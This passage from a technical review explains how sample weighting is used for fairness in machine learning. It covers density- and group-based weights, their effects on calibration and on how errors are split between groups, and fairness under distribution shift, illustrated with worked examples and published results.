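| Dataset | Best loss-based method | Gradient-based weights | Training with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 76.9% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Law school | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS | 56.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

The comparison shows which weights worked best, but it leaves out unweighted training, so it can't show whether weighting helped. Li and colleagues also found that the worst-served group in the Adult dataset was not the smallest.

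Raising the accuracy of the worst-served group does not always narrow the differences between groups. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) cites experiments in which parity did not improve and others in which equalised odds did.

*Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) combines a weighting scheme with a limit on how far training can change the model. Compared with 24 other methods on seven image, text and tabular datasets, the combination was consistently competitive. It improved worst-group accuracy whether the developers knew all, some or none of the relevant groups when choosing between models. A toy experiment indicated that both parts were necessary, which fits the finding that example weights often end up having no effect on unrestricted networks.

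### Outliers and mislabelled examples

Sparse regions contain errors as well as rare cases. Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs has 980 of common lesions, 10 of a rare kind, and 10 too blurred to be useful. If the blurred images are as isolated as the rare lesions, and both get a weight of 20 while the others get 1, the blurred images' share of the total weight rises from 1% to 14%.

Wrong labels are a smaller problem for density weights than for loss-based ones. A photograph of an ordinary mole wrongly labelled "melanoma" gets a low density weight because the image is common, but a loss-based method tends to increase its weight because its loss is high. In a sparse region where 10% of labels are wrong, density weights increase the influence of right and wrong labels equally, while loss-based weights give the wrong ones more influence. Weights based on the joint density of inputs and outcomes,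 as in the score method, partly lose this advantage because an ordinary mole labelled "melanoma" is a rare combination.

Lahoti and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in the Adult dataset. Performance fell both for their method and for distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which they had set to protect any group making up at least 20% of the data. The two did about equally well until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, after which DRO became much worse.

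They guard against outliers by keeping the adversary simple. A linear adversary can raise the weight of a whole region of inputs and outcomes, but it cannot pick out isolated errors scattered across the data. It may also miss a small group whose members do not share a simple pattern. In the debiasing autoencoder, α offers some protection against outliers because no single latent variable can contribute a factor above 1/α, but this cap also limits the weight of rare people.

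Li and colleagues propose removing outliers before computing weights. They cluster the training examples by gradient similarity and discard those that belong to no cluster. They assume that examples from a rare group affect the model in similar ways, while errors affect it in unrelated ways. They warn that clustering a small batch can misidentify minority examples as outliers, presumably because the batch contains too few of them to form a cluster. They therefore cluster the whole training set, but only once per epoch because this takes a lot of computation.

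*LiLAW* (2025) instead adapts the weights during training, using the network's confidence in each example and its disagreement with the label. The method is designed for noisy labels, but it also generally improved five measures of fairness on the Adult dataset, for groups defined by sex, race and age. The paper attributes this to cases in which a group's disadvantage makes its examples harder or more ambiguous. If the model is confidently wrong about a group's examples, they would be harder to distinguish from mislabelled data.

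### Sampling text for language models

The same trade-off between coverage and quality arises when choosing text to train language models. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) developed a sampler that embeds each text with an existing language model, estimates its density with a kernel, and selects texts with probability inversely proportional to density. This selects fewer near-duplicates and more texts on unusual topics, although the researchers note that low-density regions also contain noise and outliers.

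They compared it with a quality-based sampler, which prompts a language model to judge whether a text is informative and well formatted. They tested 19 samplers in total, training models of 60 million and 800 million parameters on between 10% and 80% of a large collection of web text. Every model processed the same total amount of text, so models trained on smaller samples saw each text more often.

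Density sampling could match training on the full collection, while quality sampling often exceeded it, even after rejecting 90% of the texts. Selecting only the lowest-density texts performed poorly. Removing low-quality text therefore helped more in training a general language model than covering the sparse regions evenly.

Sachdeva and colleagues summarised performance as the average improvement over 111 tasks, which measures neither fairness nor calibration. Density sampling could make a model better at rare dialects and worse at common ones, or make its confidence less reliable, without changing that average.

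## What happens when the weights also depend on group or outcome?

Weights that depend on both group and outcome can make a model's decisions and error rates more equal across groups, but they also change the probabilities it learns. Error rates can become more equal partly because the model misses more cases in the group where it previously missed fewer. Such weights are easiest to justify when the recorded outcomes are biased against a group.

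### Kamiran and Calders' rule

In 2012, the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published a rule that developers now use widely. Each training example gets the weight

w = P(group) · P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is the share of the data that a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. Suppose a company hired 10 of the 50 women and 30 of the 50 men in its records.

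| | People | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, hired | 10 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 20 |
| Women, not hired | 40 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men, hired | 30 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, not hired | 20 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 30 |

In the weighted data, both groups have a hiring rate of 40%. Each group's total weight and the overall hiring rate stay the same, and the effective sample size falls only from 100 to 83.

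These weights remove the link between group and outcome, but unlike inverse-density weights, they don't compensate for a group being small. If the company had hired women and men at the same rate, every weight would be 1, however few women there were.

### Density estimates for continuous outcomes

Counting works only for categories. If the outcome is an exam grade and the attribute is age, each combination may occur only once. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, therefore replace the counts with density estimates:

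w(a, y) = ρ(a) · ρ(y) / ρ(a, y)

Here a is the attribute, y is the outcome and ρ is the estimated density. One version counts the training examples within a fixed radius, and the other uses a kernel density estimate. Rescaling the age or the grade multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the exact weights, unlike inverse-density weights, do not depend on the scale.

The aim is separation, which means that predictions are independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. Xi and Yu proved that the weights achieve this on the training data if the model's other features are independent of group membership given the outcome. Under that assumption, group membership doesn't help predict the outcome in the weighted data once the other features are known, so the model ignores it. Among people with the same outcome, those other features have the same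 distribution in every group, so the predictions do too.

In the hiring example, suppose the only other feature is a skills test. Among both women and men, 80% of those hired and 20% of those not hired had passed it, so the example meets the assumption.

| | Actual hiring rate, women | Actual hiring rate, men | Prediction with weights, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the test | 50% | 86% | 73% |
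| Failed the test | 6% | 27% | 14% |

If the company uses the weighted model to select everyone with a prediction above 50%, then in both groups it selects 80% of the people who had been hired and 20% of the others. The error rates are equal, but the company selects 56% of the men and 32% of the women, so its selections don't satisfy demographic parity.

The assumption is strong. In the law school data that Xi and Yu used, it would require Black and white students with the same first-year grades to have the same distribution of admission test scores and family incomes. They tested the method by predicting grades for 22,407 Black and white law students and crime rates for 1,994 American communities. The table gives results for linear regression, averaged over 20 random splits. The separation ratio compares how likely a prediction is in two racial groups given the same outcome, and its ideal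 value is 1.

| Dataset | Method | Mean squared error | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | No weights | 0.073 | 1.240 |
| Law school | Best of three other fairness methods | 0.075 | 1.096 |
| Law school | FairReweighing, neighbour counts | 0.074 | 1.032 |
| Crime | No weights | 0.020 | 1.579 |
| Crime | Best of three other fairness methods | 0.024 | 1.130 |
| Crime | FairReweighing, neighbour counts | 0.024 | 1.099 |

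Of the methods compared, the weights brought the ratio closest to 1 on both datasets, though none of the others aims specifically at separation. On the crime data, the squared error rose by a fifth. When the researchers treated the Black, white and Asian shares of each community's population as three continuous attributes, the error rose by 25% to 35%, but the predictions' dependence on the Black and white shares fell by about three-quarters or more.

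With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, the method gives the same results as Kamiran and Calders' rule. On a heart disease dataset, it cut the gap between the sexes in the share of true cases detected from 12 percentage points to 1, while accuracy fell from 82.8% to 80.7%. Xi and Yu also tried a neural network that rates facial attractiveness, but its predictions already nearly satisfied separation without weights.

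### Weights for a continuous skin tone

Paxton and colleagues weighted images by skin tone, a continuous attribute, but not by diagnosis. They measured tone as an angle computed from the lightness and yellowness of each pixel of healthy skin, and tried eleven measures of an image's distance from the typical one, each of which gives a different set of weights.

They tested whether accuracy still depended on how many training images had a similar tone. For each measure, they sorted test images into bins and calculated the rank correlation between accuracy and the number of training images per bin. With three networks, this gives 33 correlations, where zero means no dependence.

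| Network | Closer to zero with tone weights | Closer to zero with Kamiran and Calders' weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Vision Transformer | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

The weights in the last column depend on the combination of skin type and diagnosis. Paxton and colleagues conclude that the tone weights did better in most cases, but by this count the two weightings did almost equally well, and neither helped in most of the 33 comparisons. Some bins held very few images, which makes the correlations unstable.

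Within the lightest skin type, accuracy had fallen towards the palest tones. Tone weights reduced this decline with all eleven measures for ResNet-50, but with only three for MobileNetV2 and four for the Vision Transformer. The darkest skin type had four images, and Kamiran and Calders' weights changed the number diagnosed correctly by one or two.

### Weighting rare outcomes

Some regression methods ignore groups and give more weight to rare outcomes, such as extreme rainfall. One of them, DenseWeight, uses a kernel density estimate of the recorded outcomes to find the rare ones. Shahbazi, Mohammadi and Afsharchi (2026), in *Hybrid Imbalanced Regression Through Unified Data-Level and Algorithm-Level Balancing*, combine rare outcomes with rare inputs. Their weight is

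w = 1 / (p(z) · p(y | bin))

where z is a learned representation of the example and the bin is a range of outcomes around y. They divide all the weights by the largest one, so a single outlier can dominate. If 1,000 typical examples have a joint density 1,000 times that of one outlier, the outlier carries half the total weight and the effective sample size is about 4. The loss includes a penalty on large weights, but the penalty does not depend on the model's predictions, so it does not change the fit.

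These weights are part of a pipeline that also creates synthetic examples. Adding the whole pipeline to various regression models improved their predictions on 16 benchmark datasets.

### The cost to calibration

Weights that depend on the outcome change the outcome rate at each input, while weights that depend only on the input do not. For example, if 10 of 100 near-identical lesions are malignant, and malignant lesions get a weight of 9 and benign ones a weight of 1, each class has a total weight of 90. The model then learns a 50% probability of malignancy instead of 10%.

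In general, if positives have weight a and negatives weight b, a model that fits the weighted data correctly turns a true probability p into

p′ = a·p / (a·p + b·(1 − p))

Weighting positive examples by a and negative examples by b multiplies the predicted odds by a/b. With weights of 9 and 1, a true risk of 1% is predicted as about 8%, and a true risk of 50% as 90%. The ranking of patients does not change, so neither does the AUC. But a doctor who treats every lesion with a predicted risk above 50% is treating every lesion with a true risk above 10%. When the weights depend only on the outcome, a developer can recover the true probabilities by dividing the predicted odds by 9.

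The same thing happens in regression. If a day with given conditions has a 10% chance of 50 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry, the average rainfall is 5 mm. A model trained with nine times as much weight on wet days as on dry ones predicts 25 mm.

Kamiran and Calders' weights multiply each person's odds by the overall odds divided by the odds for that person's group. In the hiring example, this factor is 2.67 for women and 0.44 for men, so a woman and a man who each have a true probability of 20% would get predictions of 40% and 10%. A model that knows only a person's sex would predict 40% for everyone, overstating the women's rate by 20 percentage points and understating the men's by 20. Because the groups' base rates differ, equal error rates require some miscalibration of this kind.

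Many models do not receive group membership as an input. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, worked out what happens to such a model when positives from the group with the lower rate get extra weight, until its rate matches the other group's. At a given input, the odds increase by a factor of

1 + (OR − 1) · ω

where OR is the ratio of the two groups' original odds and ω is the share of positives at that input who belong to the lower-rate group. In the hiring example, OR is 6. The odds would rise 3.5-fold at inputs where women make up half of the people hired, for men as well as women, and would not change where all the people hired are men.

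### Which group bears the cost

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated medical data to study how Kamiran and Calders' weights redistribute errors. They created 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six settings. One group made up 20% or 50% of the people and had a prevalence of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and the other group's prevalence was always about 10%. All recorded outcomes were correct. The main model was a logistic regression that included group membership, and it flagged people whose predicted risk was at least 50%.

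If the groups had the same prevalence, the weights made almost no difference. Otherwise they narrowed the gap in the share of cases missed, from 15.8 to 2.6 percentage points when the first group had the lower prevalence and from 10.3 to 2.1 when it had the higher. But they did so partly by missing more cases in the higher-prevalence group:

| Size of the higher-prevalence group | Rise in its share of missed cases | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrowing due to this rise |
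|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

In the first row, the share of minority cases that were missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, while the share for the majority fell by only about 2 points. In a population of 10,000, that is roughly 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would see an improvement with no apparent downside.

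The smaller group is harmed more because the weights move each group's predictions towards the overall prevalence, which is close to the majority's. A higher-prevalence group's log-odds shifted by −0.26 when it was the minority and by −0.07 when it was the majority. When the minority had the lower prevalence, it benefited instead, and its share of missed cases fell by 11.2 points.

The weights only halved the difference in how often the model flagged each group. The researchers had built in a difference of 0.7 in log-odds between people whose other features were identical, but the weights remove only the difference between the groups' prevalences of 13.5% and 10%, which is 0.34 in log-odds. The data also violate Xi and Yu's independence assumption. Belonging to the lower-prevalence group lowers the risk, so members who do become ill tend to have stronger risk factors of other kinds, which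 helps to explain why a gap in missed cases remained.

The pattern was similar for six kinds of classifier, and the higher-prevalence minority's share of missed cases rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. A decision tree had almost no gap in that setting until the weights created one of 4.3 points. Results may differ on real data, especially if the model does not use group membership or if other features are correlated with it.

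### Searching for better weights

A developer can also choose weights by testing which ones work best. Ma and colleagues first gave every combination of group and outcome the same total weight. In a simulation, this reduced the gap between the groups' shares of detected cases only from 28 percentage points to 24, because equal weight does not make the cases in one group as easy to recognise as those in the other. They then used cross-validation to search for the weights with the smallest gap, allowing accuracy to fall at most one point below that of the unweighted model. These weights reduced the gap to 17 points. On the COMPAS data, with men and women as the groups, the search also narrowed the gap more than equal weighting did.

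Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, used a genetic algorithm to choose the weights. It starts with 20 random sets of weights between 0 and 2, each with one weight for every combination of group and outcome. Over 50 generations, it keeps the sets that give the best trade-offs between predictive performance and fairness, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. The researchers compared the evolved weights with equal weights and Kamiran and Calders' weights on 11 datasets, using random forests. They scored each method by the range and quality of the trade-offs its models achieved on test data.

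| Performance measure | Fairness measure | Datasets on which evolved weights did significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 |
| AUC | Demographic parity | 7 |
| AUC | Missed cases | 5 |
| Accuracy | Missed cases | 2 |

A dataset counts here if the evolved weights beat both alternatives. Kamiran and Calders' weights did not differ significantly from equal weights on either fairness measure across the datasets as a whole.

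Part of the evolved weights' advantage may come from variety. Each method produced 1,000 models per trial. With the two fixed sets of weights, the models differed only in their random seed, while the genetic algorithm tried many different weights and so had more chances to find unusual trade-offs, including undesirable ones.

Demographic parity is particularly easy to improve in undesirable ways. Saini and colleagues give an example with six people. A model accepts nobody from a group of two and three people from a group of four. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from the first group and accepts only one person from the second. The difference in acceptance rates falls from 75 to 25 percentage points and accuracy stays at 67%, but nobody is better off, and the model now rejects two people it had accepted, one of whom deserved to be accepted.

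### When the recorded outcomes are biased

The argument for these weights is stronger if the training data record one group's outcomes unfairly. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors may miss more often in patients from racial and ethnic minorities because these patients are less likely to be screened. Mortgage records can have a similar bias if lenders rejected qualified Black applicants. A model that departs from such records may be fairer and closer to the truth.

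Suppose a clinic's records show a condition in 6% of a minority that makes up 20% of patients, and in 12% of the majority. Kamiran and Calders' weights give both groups a rate of 10.8%. If the true rate is 12% in both groups and the clinic misses half of the minority's cases, the weights correct most of the error for the minority but slightly understate the majority's risk. If 6% is the minority's true rate, the weights raise its predicted risk to nearly double the true rate.

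The training data are the same in both cases, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the results of screening a random sample of patients from each group. Ordinary test results can mislead, because the test labels usually have the same bias as the training labels. If the model correctly flags a woman whose depression nobody diagnosed, the prediction counts as a false alarm. Xi and Yu similarly note that a model can satisfy separation with respect to biased human decisions and still inherit their bias.

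## Do weights matched to the deployment population keep a model fair?

Density-ratio weights alone do not keep a model fair on a new population. They help a developer estimate from old labelled data how large a group gap will be in deployment, but reducing the gap usually takes a separate fairness constraint or penalty. In comparisons with methods designed to handle both shift and fairness, ratio-weighted models usually had larger gaps. All of the experiments described here used simulated shifts, so it is uncertain how well any of these methods would work under a real one.

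### How a fair model becomes unfair

Suppose skin lesions are either obvious or subtle. On both light and dark skin, 60% of obvious lesions and 20% of subtle ones are cancers. A model flags every obvious lesion and no subtle one. In the training data, half the lesions on each skin tone are obvious. At a new clinic, half the lesions on light skin are obvious, but only 20% of those on dark skin are.

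| | Light skin, training and clinic | Dark skin, training | Dark skin, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious lesions | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Cancers detected | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| Benign lesions flagged | 33% | 33% | 11% |

The model satisfied equalised odds exactly in training, but in the clinic it detects 75% of cancers on light skin and 43% on dark skin. The chance that a given lesion is cancer has not changed, so this is a pure covariate shift. Only one group's inputs have changed, which Havaldar, Chauhan and colleagues call an *asymmetric* shift in *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023). They expect such shifts when the training data cover one group fully and another only in part.

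Training with ratio weights would not help a flexible model here, because the correct probabilities are still 60% and 20%. To detect 75% of the cancers on dark skin, the clinic would also have to flag 56% of the subtle lesions there, which would raise the share of benign lesions flagged from 11% to 61%.

Methods that enforce fairness on the training data can have the same problem. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, tested two of them on German credit records. Both methods equalised men's and women's true positive rates (the share of actual positives that a model identifies) in training, but the gap between those rates in deployment tended to grow as the shift grew.

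### Estimating a gap before deployment

Ratio weights can reveal such a gap in advance. In the lesion example, the weights for dark skin are 0.4 for obvious lesions and 1.6 for subtle ones. Of 1,000 training lesions on dark skin, 300 are obvious cancers and 100 are subtle ones. Their weighted counts are 120 and 160, so the estimated detection rate is 120/280, or 43%. This estimate is correct and requires no diagnoses from the new clinic.

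Credit scoring has a similar problem, because a lender learns whether people repay only if it accepts them. The training population is therefore the accepted applicants, and the deployment population is everyone who applies. Suppose 90% of high earners and 60% of low earners would repay, and high earners make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B. In the past, the lender accepted 90% of high earners and 10% of low earners. A new model would accept only high earners. The table shows the new model's acceptance rate among people who would repay.

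| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among previously accepted applicants | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| Among all applicants | 86% | 50% | 36 points |

The lender can observe only the first row. It can recover the second by weighting each accepted applicant by one over the probability of acceptance, which gives high earners a weight of 1.11 and low earners a weight of 10. This fails if the lender accepted no low earners. It also fails if the lender chose among low earners for reasons missing from the records, such as a convincing interview, and those it accepted repay more often than those it turned away.

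Weighted evaluation can also show how much of a group gap comes from differences in the groups' inputs. Suppose a classifier has the following accuracy on sharp and blurred photographs:

| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sharp photographs | 90% | 86% |
| Accuracy on blurred photographs | 70% | 60% |
| Share of photographs that are sharp | 80% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 73% |

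Weighting the sharp dark-skin test images by 1.6 and the blurred ones by 0.4 gives them the same mix of sharp and blurred images as the light-skin set. The model's accuracy on them rises to 80.8%, so 7.8 points of the 13-point gap come from the difference in sharpness and 5.2 from lower accuracy on equally sharp images. Demographers use the same calculation to compare death rates between countries with different age structures.

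The split depends on which group's mix is the standard. If the light-skin images are weighted to match the dark-skin ones instead, sharpness accounts for 6 points and lower accuracy on equally sharp images for 7. Those 7 points may not be due to the model, since equally sharp images may still differ in how hard they are to diagnose. The 6 points due to sharpness may still be unacceptable, because the clinic could take better photographs.

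### When weights and a fairness constraint suffice

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, worked out conditions under which labelled training data and unlabelled deployment data are enough to find the most accurate fair model for deployment. The model uses a chosen set of features S, which may include group membership. There are two conditions:

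1. The probability of the outcome given S is the same in both populations.
2. The part of the data that the fairness criterion depends on is also the same. For demographic parity, each group must have the same distribution of S in both populations. For equalised odds, this must hold for each combination of group and outcome, and for equal true positive rates, only for the true positives in each group.

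The developer then looks for the model f that minimises

average of w(S) · error(f(S)), subject to gap(f) ≤ ε

Both the average and the gap use the training data. The weight w(S) is the density ratio for the chosen features, and ε is the largest gap allowed. The weight multiplies only the error. The constraint needs no weight because the second condition guarantees that the gap is the same in deployment as in training.

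The lesion example meets the first condition but not the second. Obvious lesions make up 75% of the cancers on dark skin in training but 43% in the clinic, so a constraint that holds in training may not hold in the clinic.

Suppose S includes group membership, and the outcome is uncertain for at least some inputs in each group. For equalised odds, these two conditions then let the weights correct only for changes in the groups' shares of the population. The first condition fixes the outcome probability at each input, and the second allows the mix of inputs within a group to change only if the group's outcome frequencies change. Together they rule out any change within a group, so each person's weight is their group's share in deployment divided by its share in training.

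The method can handle other shifts by leaving out the features they affect. The developer draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which, and marks the variables that may differ between populations. The algorithm then picks the set of features with the highest accuracy on the training data among those that meet both conditions according to the graph. If no set meets them, it returns no model. The developer cannot use data to check the conditions without outcomes from the deployment population, except for demographic parity, so the method relies on the graph being right.

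A developer with no deployment data can drop the weights. Singh and colleagues proved that, when fairness means demographic parity or equal true positive rates, the resulting model has the lowest worst-case error of any fair model across all populations that meet the conditions. Their experiments use this unweighted version, so they test the choice of features and the constraint but not the weights.

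In a simulation, models predicted flu from body temperature, exposure risk and age group. The age mix and the reliability of temperature measurements varied between sites. Under large shifts, a model without temperature was much more accurate than one with it, but it violated equalised odds more. Adding a fairness constraint removed most of the violation and reduced accuracy only slightly. When the shift was small, leaving out temperature reduced accuracy unnecessarily.

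They also predicted acute kidney injury for about 24,000 real patients, again with a simulated shift. They deleted half the women from the training data, which lowered women's share from 40% to 25%, and removed one blood test result from half the deployment records. The constraint reduced the violation of equalised odds by 47%, while the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of accuracy suited to rare outcomes, fell by 0.8%.

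### Correcting group shares before measuring the price of fairness

Even if the training and deployment data differ only in the groups' shares, leaving the shares uncorrected can make a fairness constraint look better than it is. The *price of fairness* is the best fair model's error in deployment minus that of the best model of any kind. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, point out that researchers usually compare fair models with an ordinary one trained on the wrong mix of groups. A constraint may give the underrepresented group more influence and so raise accuracy for a reason unrelated to fairness. They propose correcting the shares before measuring the price of fairness.

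Like Holstege and colleagues, they find that a partial correction is best in finite samples. They choose its strength by weighted cross-validation.

The experiment used the Adult income data, subsampled so that women made up a small share of the training records and half of the test records. The table gives accuracy on the test records.

| Training data | No correction | Full ratio | Partial correction |
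|---|---|---|---|
| 10% women | 82.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| 1% women, 200 records | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| 1% women, 500 records | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| 1% women, 1,000 records | 82.3% | 81.8% | 82.4% |

With 1% women, the full ratio did worse than no correction at every sample size, as expected if a few women carry half the total weight. The partial correction was always close to the best result, but it gained at most 0.3 points over no correction. The gain was larger on the COMPAS data, where accuracy rose from 65.2% to 66.8% when the smaller group made up 10% of the training records.

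Weighting also made the model slightly fairer. With 10% women in the Adult training data, the full ratio reduced the difference between men's and women's rates of positive decisions from 9.8 to 7.9 percentage points. A demographic parity constraint reduced the difference almost to zero, but accuracy fell to 78.5%, 4.6 percentage points below that of the partly corrected model.

In another test, with 5% women and 1,000 training records, the fair model scored 76.2%, the uncorrected model 74.8% and the partly corrected model 77.5%. The constraint lowered accuracy by 1.3 points compared with the partly corrected model, though it seemed to raise it by 1.4 points compared with the uncorrected one. This is the clearest demonstration of the paper's argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table, where the uncorrected model scored 82.3% with the same number of records and a worse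 imbalance.

The protocol requires knowing each person's group and each group's share of the deployment population. It also assumes that nothing changes within a group between training and deployment, which the researchers guaranteed by drawing the training and test records from the same dataset. Asiaee and Aryan warn against using a measured loss in performance as an argument against fairness constraints, which may be worth that loss.

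### Preparing for the worst outcomes

If inputs change within groups, as in the lesion example, the developer needs to control the gap in deployment without knowing the outcomes there. Rezaei and colleagues treat this as a game between two players. One chooses predictions to minimise the log loss in deployment plus a penalty for unequal true positive rates. The other, an adversary, chooses the unknown outcome probabilities to maximise the same total. These probabilities must match the average relationships between features and outcomes in the training data, as well as an estimate of how many people in each deployment group have a positive outcome.

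The method uses the density ratio upside down, as training density over deployment density. Without the fairness penalty, the prediction satisfies

log odds = [p(x)/q(x)] · θ·x

where θ is a list of learned coefficients. Suppose θ·x is 2. Where the two densities are equal, the prediction is 88%. Where the training density is a tenth of the deployment density, the log odds fall to 0.2 and the prediction to 55%. The model therefore becomes less certain where it has little training data to go on, whereas ordinary ratio weighting would give the few examples there a weight of 10.

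The fairness penalty compares the groups' true positive rates using the adversary's outcomes in place of the real ones. A search then finds the penalty strength that makes the expected gap zero. This keeps the real gap small only if the adversary's outcomes approximate the real ones well enough.

The researchers simulated shifts along the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. They drew 40% of each dataset for training, moving the centre of the sample along this direction and narrowing its spread. They drew a deployment sample of the same size from the remaining records. They tested three strengths of shift on four datasets, with ten random draws each. The comparison methods included logistic regression with density-ratio weights and a version that combined the weights with a fairness constraint.

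The robust method had the smallest average gap in true positive rates in 11 of the 12 settings. The paper presents the gaps and error rates as graphs rather than exact figures, but the pattern differed between datasets:

| Dataset | People | Groups | Robust method compared with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,167 | Race | Smallest gap, but more error than two of the other methods |
| German credit | 1,000 | Sex | Smallest gap, with competitive error |
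| Drug use | 1,885 | Race | Smallest gap and error under stronger shifts, but not the smallest gap under the weakest |
| Heart arrhythmia | 452 | Sex | Smallest gap, with slightly more error |

On COMPAS, the best fairness penalty was close to zero under the larger shifts, so a method with no fairness constraint and another that ignored the shift did almost as well. The simulated shift itself seems to have made the groups' true positive rates more equal, so these settings are an easy test of fairness.

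The results also depend on how well one can estimate the ratio. The researchers used a kernel density estimate on only the first two principal components and capped the ratio at 10. In the 2020 version of the paper, Rezaei and colleagues limited extreme ratios differently and reported the smallest gap in 10 of the 12 settings. They also found that estimating the density in two dimensions worked much better than in one.

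### Learning weights from 50 deployment examples

Havaldar and colleagues address a harder case, in which the developer has only about 50 unlabelled examples from the deployment population. That is too few to estimate densities well, so their method learns the ratio while it trains the model. It minimises

training loss + λ₁ · average of e^(−r(x)) · H(x) + λ₂ · D

The average runs over the deployment examples. H(x) is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is highest at a predicted probability of 50% and zero when the model is certain. D is the distance between the two groups' representations in the deployment sample, and r(x) is an estimate of training density over deployment density. A second network, trained to maximize the total loss, produces r. The values of r must average 1 over the deployment examples, and their reciprocals must average 1 over the training examples.

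The second term pushes predictions away from 50% on inputs that are more common in deployment than in training, whereas the robust method pulls them towards 50%. The entropy has a weight of 0.90 when r is 0.1, but only 0.05 when r is 3.

Havaldar and colleagues justified the more decisive approach by proving that the training loss plus a multiple of the entropy term is an upper limit on the deployment loss, provided the model never badly underestimates an outcome's probability. Confident mistakes violate this condition. If the model gives a 1% probability to an outcome that happens half the time, the multiple must be at least 50. The researchers compared models trained separately on the training and test data and found that the ratio of their predicted probabilities exceeded 5 for at most four examples, but they trained neither model with the entropy term, which encourages confidence.

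They also point out that their finite-sample guarantee, unlike the one for ratio weighting, does not get worse as the weights become more variable. With 50 deployment examples, however, it is very loose. If λ₁ is 1 and the guarantee holds with 90% probability, one of its error terms alone is 0.58, and the loss cannot exceed 1.

The researchers again simulated shifts along the first principal component, by making records at one end far more likely to enter the test set. They used four datasets and repeated each experiment 50 times. The ratio-weighted comparisons used KLIEP and least squares to estimate the weights, and included the same penalty on differences between the groups' representations. On 2,213 records from the Adult data, with men and women as the groups, the results were:

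| Method | Error | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.7% | 5.8 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 18.4% | 3.2 points |
| KLIEP weights with group penalty | 20.8% | 4.4 points |
| Least-squares weights with group penalty | 19.4% | 6.7 points |
| Robust minimax method | 33.6% | 11.9 points |
| Learned weights with entropy term | 14.8% | 3.0 points |

Adversarial debiasing trains a network so that a second network cannot predict people's groups from the first one's representation. It does not correct for the distribution shift, but it had a smaller gap and lower error than either ratio-weighted method.

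Both ratio-weighted models made more errors than the ordinary network, but the weights may not be the cause. The penalty on group differences can itself increase errors if the model learns its predictions from one population and matches the groups in another. When the researchers removed the entropy term from their own method and kept the penalty, its error rose from 14.8% to 23.8%. In the lesion example, such a penalty would make the representations of dark-skinned patients in the clinic resemble those of light-skinned patients, so the model would base its predictions for both groups mainly on what it had learned from light skin.

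The robust method did far worse here than in its designers' tests. One likely reason is that they gave it 40% of each dataset as unlabelled deployment data, about 180 to 2,500 people, rather than the 50 people used here. Each team also compared its own method with others' methods on shifts it had designed, which tends to favour the new method.

The new method's remaining gap in equalised odds varied greatly between datasets. It was 0.075 on the Adult data and 0.077 on the arrhythmia data, but 0.328 on data about crime in American communities, where the method's error was 35%. On the drug data, the gap was only 0.002, with an error of 33%. A model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction also has almost no gap, so a gap that small is not necessarily a success. The variance of the ratio-weighted models' error on the drug data was up to 20 to 40 times as high as the new method's.

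In further tests, the researchers shifted only one group's inputs. All the methods made fewer errors than when both groups shifted, but fairness, measured by equalised odds, deteriorated more.

### Balancing what a generative model produces

Ratio weighting affects fairness more directly when the aim is to change the mix of groups a model generates. In *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020) trained a model to generate face images, using a large, unbalanced collection and a smaller, balanced reference set. Neither set needed labels for sex or any other attribute. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, used it to estimate density-ratio weights for the large collection, and gave each reference image a weight of 1.

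In one test, 90% of the faces in the large collection and half of those in the reference set were female, so the ideal weights are 0.56 for women and 5 for men. The classifier's log loss was 0.605, close to the best possible value of 0.591, so its estimates were probably good. An attribute classifier counted 52 women and 48 men among 100 faces generated after weighted training. Women made up 67% of a sample from a model trained without weights.

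Bias was measured as the distance between the average group probabilities of the generated images and those of the reference set. Weighting reduced this distance by 49.3% compared with equal weights, averaged over reference sets ranging from a tenth of the size of the large collection to the same size. The reduction was 23.9% with 80% women instead of 90%, and 32.5% with four groups defined by sex and black hair. Image quality was slightly lower with weighting, but training on the reference set alone produced no recognisable faces.

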